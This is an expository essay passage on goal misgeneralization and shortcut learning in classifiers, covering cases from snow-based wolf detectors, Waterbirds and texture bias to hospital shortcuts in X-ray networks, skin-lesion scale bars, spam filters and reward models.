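The cow classifier is hypothetical, so nobody can run experiments on it. Real image classifiers have learned snow, backgrounds and textures instead of what their makers wanted. Experiments on them bear on two conditions in the definition by Shah and colleagues: whether the classifier competently does some other task, and whether it keeps the ability to do the intended one, so that brief tuning would bring it out.

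### Scoring worse than a coin toss

Accuracy well below chance suggests that a classifier is following a coherent but wrong rule. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of two kinds of animal. A classifier whose labels have nothing to do with the photos will get about half of them right, so accuracy near 50% suggests that the classifier has broken down. A classifier that gets only 10% right has not broken down, because swapping its two labels would make it right 90% of the time. Its labels carry a lot of information about the photos, and it most likely follows a rule that usually gives the wrong label in this test.

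Both inferences depend on which photos are in the test. The cow classifier got 0 out of 100 on the beach photos, but all of those photos showed cows, so a network that answers "camel" whenever a photo looks unfamiliar would also have got 0. Adding 100 photos of camels on grass would distinguish that network from a classifier that relies on the background. The background classifier would get the new photos wrong as well, while the other network would get them all right and score 50% overall.

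A classifier that consistently follows a wrong rule can also score exactly at chance. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines the "spurious ratio" of a wrong rule as the share of examples on which it gives the right label. This ratio is the accuracy of a classifier that follows the rule perfectly. For the background rule, the ratio is 1 on the training photos and 0 on photos of cows on beaches and camels on grass. If half of the cows and half of the camels stand on grass and the rest stand on sand, the ratio is 0.5, so a classifier that sorts perfectly by background has the same accuracy as random guessing.

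In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained networks on pairs of pictures in which a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 always came with a truck. On pairs combined at random, networks trained with ordinary methods were no more than 50% accurate. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) scored similar networks separately on each combination and found 0% accuracy on the worst one. The networks were relying on the digit instead of the vehicle, which was not clear from the 50% average.

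Sometimes the wrong feature is mostly missing from the new data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes a text classifier that sorted online discussion posts into Christianity and atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, partly by using header information and authors' names. It scored only 57.3% on a balanced set of websites about the two subjects, probably because websites contain few of those clues. The classifier had learned a coherent wrong rule but could rarely apply it to the websites, so it is hard to say that it was competently doing something else there. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the posts (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%), so anyone who chose between the two by test score would have picked the one that generalized worse.

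### Snow, unfamiliar places and elephant skin

The clearest real example of a coherent wrong rule in an image classifier is a wolf and husky classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built for another experiment and Shah and colleagues describe in their appendix. Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 photos with snow behind every wolf and behind none of the huskies, ran them through an early layer of an existing image network, and trained a simple classifier on the output. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the photo, and "husky" otherwise.

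The researchers tested whether people would notice that the classifier was relying on snow. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed the students which parts of each photo had most influenced the answer. They estimated this by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered versions of that photo. After seeing these explanations, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

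Ribeiro and colleagues did not try to teach the classifier about huskies in snow. Its input was the output of an early layer of a neural network, which may not contain enough information to tell huskies from wolves. The classifier is also an odd case of misgeneralization because the researchers made it bad on purpose.

In photos from the wild, a label rarely appears with one background so consistently. Beery and colleagues used photos from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background hardly changes between photos from the same camera, and no photographer chooses the scene. They trained a network on 13,553 photos from ten places in the American Southwest to name 15 kinds of animal. They then tested it on photos taken at the same places on other days, and on photos from nine new places. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

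| | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Full photos | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Photos cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The network still named about 59% of the animals correctly at the new places, whereas random guessing among 15 kinds would get about 7% right. It must have used more than the background, which alone could not have helped in places it had never seen. It probably still relied on the background to some extent, because each place has its own mix of species and the scenery helps to predict the animal. Cropping the photos to remove most of the scenery roughly halved the errors in both familiar and new places, but the error rate in new places was still more than twice as high. Differences in lighting and camera angle may explain part of the remaining gap.

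Error rates like these don't show whether the wrong answers followed a pattern. If the network tended to name whichever species was common at the familiar place that looked most similar, one could say it was partly recognizing places. If its errors had no such pattern, the drop would be an ordinary loss of capability. Researchers still use the photos to study this problem. *WildIng* (2026) proposes a model for recognizing wildlife across regions and tests it on these photos and on others from the African savanna.

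Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested shape against texture with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four image networks sorted each image into one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network design from 2015, chose the texture 77.9% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 57.1% and 82.8% of the time.

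A network that had broken down would have matched shape and texture about equally often, so ResNet-50 was clearly following texture. However, these percentages leave out answers that matched neither, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. The 77.9% measures preference and does not show that the network classified textures near-optimally, the standard that Shah and colleagues set for their main examples.

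Texture predicted the labels well in the networks' training photos, which came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photos, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. They then repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, which shows that the network's design did not force it to rely on texture.

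### Retraining only the last layer

The experiments so far provide little evidence about whether a classifier could quickly learn the intended task. Much of that evidence comes from Waterbirds, a set of artificial photos in which researchers pasted birds onto landscapes. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training photos, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that in the test photos, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

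Of the 4,795 training photos, only 240 show a bird on the background usually paired with the other kind of bird. A network that used only the background would score about 95% on photos with the same mix, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network has learned to recognize the birds. Researchers therefore divide the photos into four groups (each kind of bird on each kind of background) and report accuracy for the group where the network does worst. A network that used only the background would score 0% on this measure.

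Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that networks trained on such data learn about the birds as well, and that the problem lies mainly in the last layer. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary training photos in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others. What remains turns each photo into a list of numbers, called features.
3. Collect a small set of photos with equal numbers from all four groups, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
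4. Train a new last layer on these photos. This layer only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results for each label.

The new last layer can only give more weight to features that the frozen layers already compute, so it cannot learn new features for recognizing a duck. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on two image tasks and two text tasks.

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
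|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic or neutral comment | Mentions of groups such as Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The improvement on Waterbirds came with a drop in average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, with each group weighted by how common it was in training. Average accuracy fell because the background had been helping the model classify images in the common groups.

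In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on photos in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94% in its worst group without any retraining. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. So the first network could recognize the birds almost as well as one that had never seen a misleading background, but on the ordinary test the backgrounds had outweighed the birds in its predictions.

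Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a label on a Waterbirds photo is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In a made-up example, a duck might add 3 points for "waterbird" and a forest 4 points for "landbird", so the network answers "landbird". With a grey background, the duck's 3 points lead it to answer "waterbird". Like the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, such a network has something closer to a mixed goal than to a rule that uses only the bird or only the background.

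### Whether a new last layer is a new classifier

These results seem to meet the quick-tuning test, because the retraining takes little time or data and the network then does the intended task well. Shah and colleagues applied the test at least as loosely to their flight-booking assistant, since they allowed anyone to change its three weights by hand. Retraining a last layer also means choosing better weights for features that the model already computes.

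One can object that the method discards the part of the network that made the decisions and trains a replacement on examples of the intended rule. The result shows that the features contain information about the birds, but not that the original classifier could use it. A simple classifier can often extract some information even from a network with random weights. On this view, the network that recognizes the birds after retraining is a new classifier made from parts of the old one.

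Taken strictly, this objection would rule out the quick-tuning test entirely, because further training changes any model, including an agent. The experiment with grey backgrounds also answers much of the objection for Waterbirds, because it kept the original last layer. The remaining question is how much of the ability the network already had and how much the retraining supplied. The definition addresses this by comparing the tuned model with one that learns the task from scratch.

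For Waterbirds, the network's earlier training complicates this comparison. The network had already learned to classify ImageNet, which includes many kinds of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues report results for another method that trains on only a balanced subset of the Waterbirds photos. The smallest of the four groups has 56 photos, so this subset can contain at most 224, yet the method reached 89.1% accuracy in the worst group without first learning to rely on backgrounds. Much of the ability to recognize birds therefore probably came from ImageNet. The definition requires only that the model have the ability, wherever it came from, so the Waterbirds classifier still meets it, but training on misleading photos may have done little more than preserve an ability the network already had.

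Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this complication by training small networks from scratch on paired pictures. One picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which predicted the label perfectly in training. The other was a second digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. All the networks relied on the 0 or 1 and scored 0% in their worst group. With a new last layer, they could identify the second digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognize than a 0 or 1. When even 1% of the training pairs broke the pattern, however, the networks also contained the information about cars and trucks.

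These networks are real counterparts of the two imagined cow classifiers, one of which computes the animal's outline but doesn't use it, while the other never computes it. Both kinds of network had identical scores in the worst group, but by Shah and colleagues' definition, those that ignored the clothing had misgeneralized their goal, while those that ignored the cars and trucks had something closer to a capability failure.

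Retraining only the last layer of a network partly reduces its preference for texture. In Kirichenko and colleagues' measurements, a standard ResNet-50 chose shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on the repainted pictures raised this to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% for a network trained on those pictures from the start. Either the standard network has only a limited ability to recognize shapes, or a new last layer is not enough to bring that ability out. A low preference for shape does not prove a low ability to recognize it. Another network was trained on both kinds of pictures and then again on ordinary photos. It chose shape only 20.5% of the time but located objects in photos better than the standard network did, which suggests that it had learned more about their shapes.

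### Patterns that people cannot see

People can see the snow and the grass in a photo, but they cannot see what makes a classifier misread a slightly altered panda. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such errors often come from patterns that really do predict the label. Write y for the correct label, which is +1 or −1, and f(x) for the value of some feature of the image x, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if

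E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all images. In other words, the feature tends to be high for one label and low for the other. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after someone has changed each image in the worst way allowed:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Here δ is a change too small for people to notice. A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but not robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, because both lower the loss.

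To test whether such features matter, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they would alter a photo of a dog imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photos from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten labels. In one version, they chose the wrong labels at random, and the new network's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

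In the other version, the researchers replaced each label according to a fixed scheme, so that all dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned only from the visible shapes would have called dogs "cats" and scored close to 0% on ordinary photos. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the invisible patterns, even though the visible shapes also predicted the training labels.

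If the altered panda works in this way, the classifier's mistake looks less like a breakdown. Langosco and colleagues cite this work when they give adversarial examples as a hard case. Altered images that fool one network often fool others with different designs, and Ilyas and colleagues explain this by saying that the networks learn similar patterns. If they are right, the patterns are a property of the photos and not only of one network. "Responds to invisible patterns" is then not as empty a description as the bottle cap's objective, even though nobody can describe the patterns without referring to the classifier.

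Some altered images work differently. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool one network but not others and are useless for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such images "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. Mistakes of this kind are much more like capability failures than goal misgeneralization. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the other cases too, on the grounds that a really useful feature should help a network learn good general representations of images, not just one set of labels.

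The view that only the panda classifier's capabilities could have failed may therefore be right for some altered images and wrong for others. One way to find out is to train a new network on altered images, as in the experiment with mislabelled pictures, and check whether it learns anything useful. This test requires a whole training set of altered images, so it can classify a method of fooling networks but not an individual image such as the panda.

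### Faces with the wrong word on them

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI treat an ambiguous image classifier as a simplified case of goal misgeneralization. Their benchmark, HappyFaces, consists of photos of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled photos, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD". The benchmark also includes unlabelled photos, and in some of these the word contradicts the expression.

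An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled photos will probably use the word, because it is easier to recognize than a smile. This may not be a mistake, since the makers might have wanted a tool to extract text. The benchmark therefore requires two classifiers, one for the word and one for the face, and a person can choose between them by labelling a single photo in which the word and face disagree. Two classifiers that both used the word would average 75% on a balanced test, because one would get everything right and the other would be right on the half of the photos where word and face agree. Only scores above 75% show that an algorithm has found both rules.

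An earlier method, by Lee and colleagues, trains one network with two outputs, called heads. Both heads must classify the labelled photos correctly, and the training pushes their answers on the unlabelled photos to be statistically independent. With cows and camels, one head might sort by animal and the other by background, and one labelled photo of a cow in a desert would show which head to keep. The researchers tested the method on Waterbirds, using labelled photos that included no exceptions. Two networks trained in the ordinary way reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and the two-headed network reached 82.4% after the researchers used a few labels to choose the better head.

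Independence is a good target if the two rules disagree on about half of the unlabelled photos, but in practice contradictory photos may be much rarer. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, ask the heads to disagree only where they are already most inclined to. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled photos, and the researchers assume that the rules disagree on at least 10% of them. In each round, the method finds the 50 photos for which "head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1" is most probable, and adds this loss for each:

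−log p₁(0 | x) − log p₂(1 | x)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two heads give to an answer for the photo x. The loss is low when both heads are confident in their opposite answers. The method does the same for the 50 photos where the reverse disagreement is most probable, and it leaves the other photos alone. (In practice, it works through the photos in small batches and raises the required amount of disagreement gradually.)

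On the standard version of Waterbirds, one head classified the bird correctly in 92.8% of test photos and the other classified the background correctly in 90.7%, although the network received no background labels. These results came from a setting that assumed the heads would disagree on at least half of the photos. When that assumption was lowered to 10%, the background head's accuracy was 74.0%. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to this choice and that the heads may also learn to disagree about some unrelated feature.

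In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to the agent that ran past the coin. Their agent explored, without reward, levels where the coin was in random places, and worked out two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for going right. A person then had to answer only one question to select the correct one.

One method can help with both problems, which is a practical reason to study them together. This is weaker evidence that the classifier has a goal, because one can describe the classifier's problem without mentioning goals. An algorithm could sort the photos of faces into four piles by appearance and use the labels to name two of the piles, which would leave two sensible ways to name the others. Lee and colleagues, whose method does much the same thing, describe the problem as underspecified data. In CoinRun, by contrast,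 an agent that has chosen the right reward function must still find its way to the coin.

The figures for texture and last-layer retraining date from 2018 to 2022 and mostly describe networks that can only label their inputs. They do not show how often the vision-language models of 2026, which learn from far more varied pictures and can discuss them, rely on backgrounds or textures. The underlying problem remains, however. Daniels and colleagues were still working on underspecification in 2025, and wrote that methods for examining networks from the inside were far from reliably predicting how those networks will behave out of distribution.

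## Failures of medical classifiers and spam filters in use

In the experiments on pasted birds and handwritten digits, researchers built the misleading feature into the data. Hospital archives and email contain patterns that nobody put there on purpose, and engineers often notice them only after a model has learned them. For each failure, it helps to ask what other task the model was in effect performing, how well it performed that task, and whether the failure could be an ordinary loss of accuracy. Of the systems below, the X-ray networks were research models, the skin-cancer classifiers were approved for sale, and the spam filter was handling real mail.

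### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested it on new X-rays from both places and on 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

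| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, about as well as it did within either of the hospitals it was trained on. The high score of 0.931 on the combined test therefore needs explaining, rather than any loss of ability at a new hospital.

This is because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Answering "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai X-ray and for no others would find 91% of the cases and correctly clear 80% of the rest. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. The network seems to have combined information about the hospital with some real ability to detect pneumonia. About three quarters of the comparisons in the combined test are between a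 Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. To produce the scores in the table, the network must have ranked about 98% or more of these pairs correctly, far more than for patients from the same hospital. Part of the difference may be medical, since most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token wasn't necessary, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% confidence. These results show that a network can easily learn to recognize the hospital, but they don't measure how well the pneumonia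 network did so, because it wasn't trained to report the hospital.

The best evidence that the hospital influenced the pneumonia scores comes from an experiment with artificial training sets. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the trained network scored 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the combined test but only 0.641 in Indiana. The second network may have learned less about pneumonia because the hospital predicted it so well. This is uncertain because the Indiana collection contained only 39 cases and the margins of error for the two Indiana scores overlap.

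This case is on Shah and colleagues' list of image classifiers with misgeneralized goals, but it fits their definition poorly. The other task was roughly to estimate how common pneumonia was at the hospital that took the X-ray. In Indiana, that estimate would be the same for every patient, so the original network must have ranked patients by something else, and it ranked them about as well as it did patients at the hospitals it was trained on. The shortcut mainly made the network seem more accurate than it was.

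### COVID-19 X-rays from two collections

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to find out what they learned. The positive examples were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative examples came from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays, all taken before the pandemic. Whether an X-ray was labeled positive could therefore always be predicted from its collection, just as the animal could always be predicted from the ground in the cow photos.

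The networks lost about half of their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of disease, which suggests that fewer visible signs in the Spanish patients could not alone explain it. The gap also appeared when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set.

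A fall in accuracy does not show which shortcut a network uses, so DeGrave and colleagues altered the images. X-rays carry a small marker that shows which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the collections. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually were in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

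These changes show that features with no medical meaning influenced the answers, but not that the networks were still performing another task competently in Valencia, because none of the X-rays there came from either of the original collections. Similarly, the text classifier that sorted discussion posts by their headers had few headers to use on websites. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. If so, the networks failed in Valencia in large part because they lacked the intended ability, a weakness the shortcut had hidden during testing.

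### Ink and rulers beside a mole

Another case on Shah and colleagues' list is a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to answer "malignant" when a photo contained a ruler. Their source is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a commentary on bringing such classifiers into medical practice. This pattern alone is weak evidence that the classifier relied on the ruler, because doctors may be more likely to measure lesions that look dangerous. Later studies avoided this problem by photographing the same lesions with and without the suspected feature, or by editing the photos to add or remove it.

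*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, drew on the skin with violet surgical ink, and photographed them again. They also cropped the marked photos to remove the ink. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of lesions.

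| Photos | Melanomas found (of 23) | Moles called melanoma (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same in every version, so harder cases can't explain the false alarms. Cropping the images, with no retraining, also shows that the classifier could still recognize melanomas.

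Even so, this classifier was doing the intended task with a strong bias, and calling it an ink detector would be misleading. Its labels matched the presence or absence of melanoma in 71% of the 260 uncropped photos, and the presence or absence of ink in 66%. When all the lesions had ink around them, melanomas still usually scored higher than moles (AUC 0.922). The ink raised the scores of both, and a higher cut-off for marked photos would probably have prevented many of the false alarms. The study suggests that the classifier may have acquired this bias because ink was common in its training photos of melanomas.

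Scale bars could have a much larger effect. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to photos of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They gave the photos to Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. Without a scale bar, it called 13 of the moles melanomas. Four of the scale bars raised this number to at least 60, and one of those four raised it to all 107.

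With that scale bar, the classifier comes closer to detecting the bar than to detecting melanoma. Across photos with that bar and photos with no bar, its answers matched the presence of the bar about 86% of the time and the presence of melanoma only about 52% of the time. The other two scale bars did not significantly increase false alarms, so "detects rulers" is too general a description. Nobody has shown which details of the harmful scale bars the classifier responds to.

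### How a word-based spam filter goes out of date

A simple spam filter learns how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. Suppose its makers sort 1,000 messages of each kind by hand and count these words:

| Word | Spam containing it | Ordinary mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| click | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| meeting | 20 | 200 | 0.1 |
| agenda | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |

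To score a new message, the filter starts with the overall odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word it finds. This assumes the words are independent evidence, which is not quite true. If half of all mail is spam, the starting odds are 1 to 1. A message with "prize" and "click" then has odds of 1 × 20 × 3 = 60 to 1, or a 98% probability of being spam. The filter in this example blocks anything above 90%.

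A sender can get past this filter by writing "pr1ze". The filter has no record of that word, so only "click" counts, and the probability of spam falls to 75%. Or the sender can keep both words and add "meeting" and "agenda". The odds become 60 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.3 to 1, a probability of 23%.

Ordinary mail can change too. If a company starts a prize draw for its staff, "prize" might appear in 150 of every 1,000 ordinary messages. The correct ratio for "prize" then falls to about 1.3, and a message with "prize" and "click" has an 80% probability of being spam. The filter still calculates 98% and blocks the company's own announcements.

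It is simpler to say that the filter has outdated information about words than that it now performs a different task, detecting messages that would have been spam last year. The filter still detects those messages as well as ever, but every outdated model continues to do well by its old standards. If that counted as performing a different task, any change in the world would become evidence of a wrong goal.

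Unlike the spam filter's table of words, the cow classifier's background rule was bad from the beginning. An engineer who discovered on the first day that the classifier ignored the animal would have rejected it, even if no cow ever appeared on a beach. The same engineer could have read the table and approved it, since "prize" was good evidence of spam at the time. This test seems a reasonable way to separate a learned shortcut from a rule that has gone out of date, although the published definitions do not state it.

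When a spam filter fails on new words, the quick-tuning test of Shah and colleagues also suggests a lack of capability more than a wrong goal. The filter can learn "pr1ze" from some newly sorted messages, but an untrained filter would need about as many, because the trained filter's counts for other words don't help it learn this one.

### Ordinary mail from the year 2010

On 1 January 2010, the open-source spam filter SpamAssassin began to penalize ordinary messages because of their date. SpamAssassin adds up the points for each rule that a message matches and, by default, treats the message as spam if the total reaches 5. One rule, FH_DATE_PAST_20XX, matched any year from 2010 to 2099, according to the pattern that Edo (2010) posted to a mailing list. The rule was presumably meant to catch spam with a false future date.

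The official notice, *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (O'Shea, 2010), states that the rule added as many as 3.6 points to most mail dated 2010 or later. A harmless message with 2 points from other rules could therefore exceed the limit. One of the filter's developers wrote in *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010), on jmason.ie, that the filter wrongly classified about 2% of ordinary mail as spam in the first 13 hours.

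Although a person wrote the pattern, a program chose its score. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes how about 15 volunteers sorted roughly a million real messages by hand for an earlier version, and how software then looked for the scores that classified the most messages correctly. The sources disagree about the software. The post on jmason.ie credits a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the scores and keeps the better ones, but Apache's *How are the scores assigned?* describes a simple neural network and says that only older versions used a genetic algorithm. In either case, the program fitted the scores to mail from before 2010, when a date in the 2010s was false and a high score made sense.

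The harm required both the bad pattern and its score of 3.5 points. The pattern would have made almost no difference with a score of 0.1, and 3.5 points might have been reasonable for a better pattern. The developer suggested that the program should not give so many points to a simple rule unless a person has checked it.

This failure has the same structure as the cow example. "Dated 2010 or later" and "dated in the future" matched the same messages until midnight on New Year's Eve, when 2010 began. Unlike the ratio for "prize", the rule was wrong from the beginning. It identified mail dated 2010 or later almost perfectly, though that was not its intended task, and the failure was clearly not a gradual loss of accuracy.

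The filter as a whole is a weaker example, because it still handled most ordinary mail correctly. It could still filter well, since users could repair it by adding one line that set the rule's score to zero. The rule's pattern most clearly performed an unintended task, but it was handwritten rather than learned. If goal misgeneralization means that training produced the wrong goal, SpamAssassin qualifies only to the extent that training gave the mistake in that pattern too much influence.

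Lee Maguire noticed the problem more than a year before the failure. Maguire could spot it because the rule was a single readable line. The developers corrected the rule in their working version but forgot to copy the correction into the released one.

### Finding the shortcut afterwards

The pneumonia network had nearly seven million parameters, and no one could read a rule about hospitals in them. Researchers usually have to guess what such a network relies on and then test the guess, so they can miss clues they haven't thought of. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those of its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy. They learned only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

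The researchers also couldn't fully separate the effect of the hospital from other differences in their data. Mount Sinai's patients were older on average than those at the other sites. The software that labelled its X-rays counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, so the label meant something slightly different there. Some of a network's errors at another hospital could come from this difference in labels rather than from a shortcut.

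A classifier can rely on several shortcuts at once. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) examined seven possible shortcuts in photos of skin: dark corners, hair, gel edges, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. For pneumonia, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that a network did better at other hospitals after it was trained to ignore whether the X-ray passed through the patient from the front or the back. The direction of the X-ray was therefore a misleading clue in such data, as well as the hospital. If one clue is removed, a network may rely more on another.

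Researchers can also check a dataset for misleading clues before a diagnostic model fails. They can train a network to separate positive from negative images using only a property such as sharpness, which should be impossible if that property is unrelated to the label. This method can rule out only the properties they test. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found misleading differences in sharpness and contrast in one public set of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three sets curated by medical professionals.

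The diagnosed shortcuts come from models built between about 2018 and 2021, so they do not show how common shortcuts are in medical systems in 2026. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, still treats shortcuts as a major obstacle. It states that they are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding more data does not necessarily help. But it presents tools for checking collections of X-rays and does not test current diagnostic models.

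Testing a model at a new hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex at other hospitals too, so a model that used these clues might keep part of its score without detecting the disease. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and these tubes are often visible in X-rays labelled as showing the condition. A network that learned to detect the tubes could score well at every hospital that uses them but miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has no tube yet.

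## Reward models and value functions that score the wrong thing

Doctors and mail systems act directly on a classifier's labels. Other models affect the world indirectly, through a second model that learns from their outputs. For example, a reward model is trained to score a language model's answers as people would, and engineers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. The reward model takes no actions, but its errors can change what the language model learns to do.

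### Learning a score from pairs of answers

People find it easier to compare two answers than to score each one, so engineers usually show them a pair and ask which is better. In an example from *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), the task is to name two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected one is a full sentence that lists sharks, whales and dolphins.

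The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose the untrained model gives the short answer a score of 1 and the long one a score of 2. The formula gives a probability of 27% to the person's choice, the short answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, about 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the short answer's score and lowering the long one's. If the scores become 3 and 1, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

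This pair fits several rules. The person may have preferred the answer that names exactly two species, but a model that scores shorter answers higher would rank the pair the same way. Reward models can therefore be underspecified in the same way as the cow classifier.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The scores rank answers, including ones that nobody has written yet. A system can use this ranking to choose which of two answers to produce, so the ranking is closer to a goal than a label like "cow", which does not rank one photo above another. A reward model can supply the explicit objective that an optimizer needs under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it does no searching.

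The score's direction of fit also changes after training. During the reward model's training, engineers correct the score whenever it doesn't match a person's choice, just as the detective in Anscombe's story would correct his record if it didn't match what the shopper bought. Afterwards, they correct the language model when its output gets a low score, just as the shopper would change his purchases to match his list.

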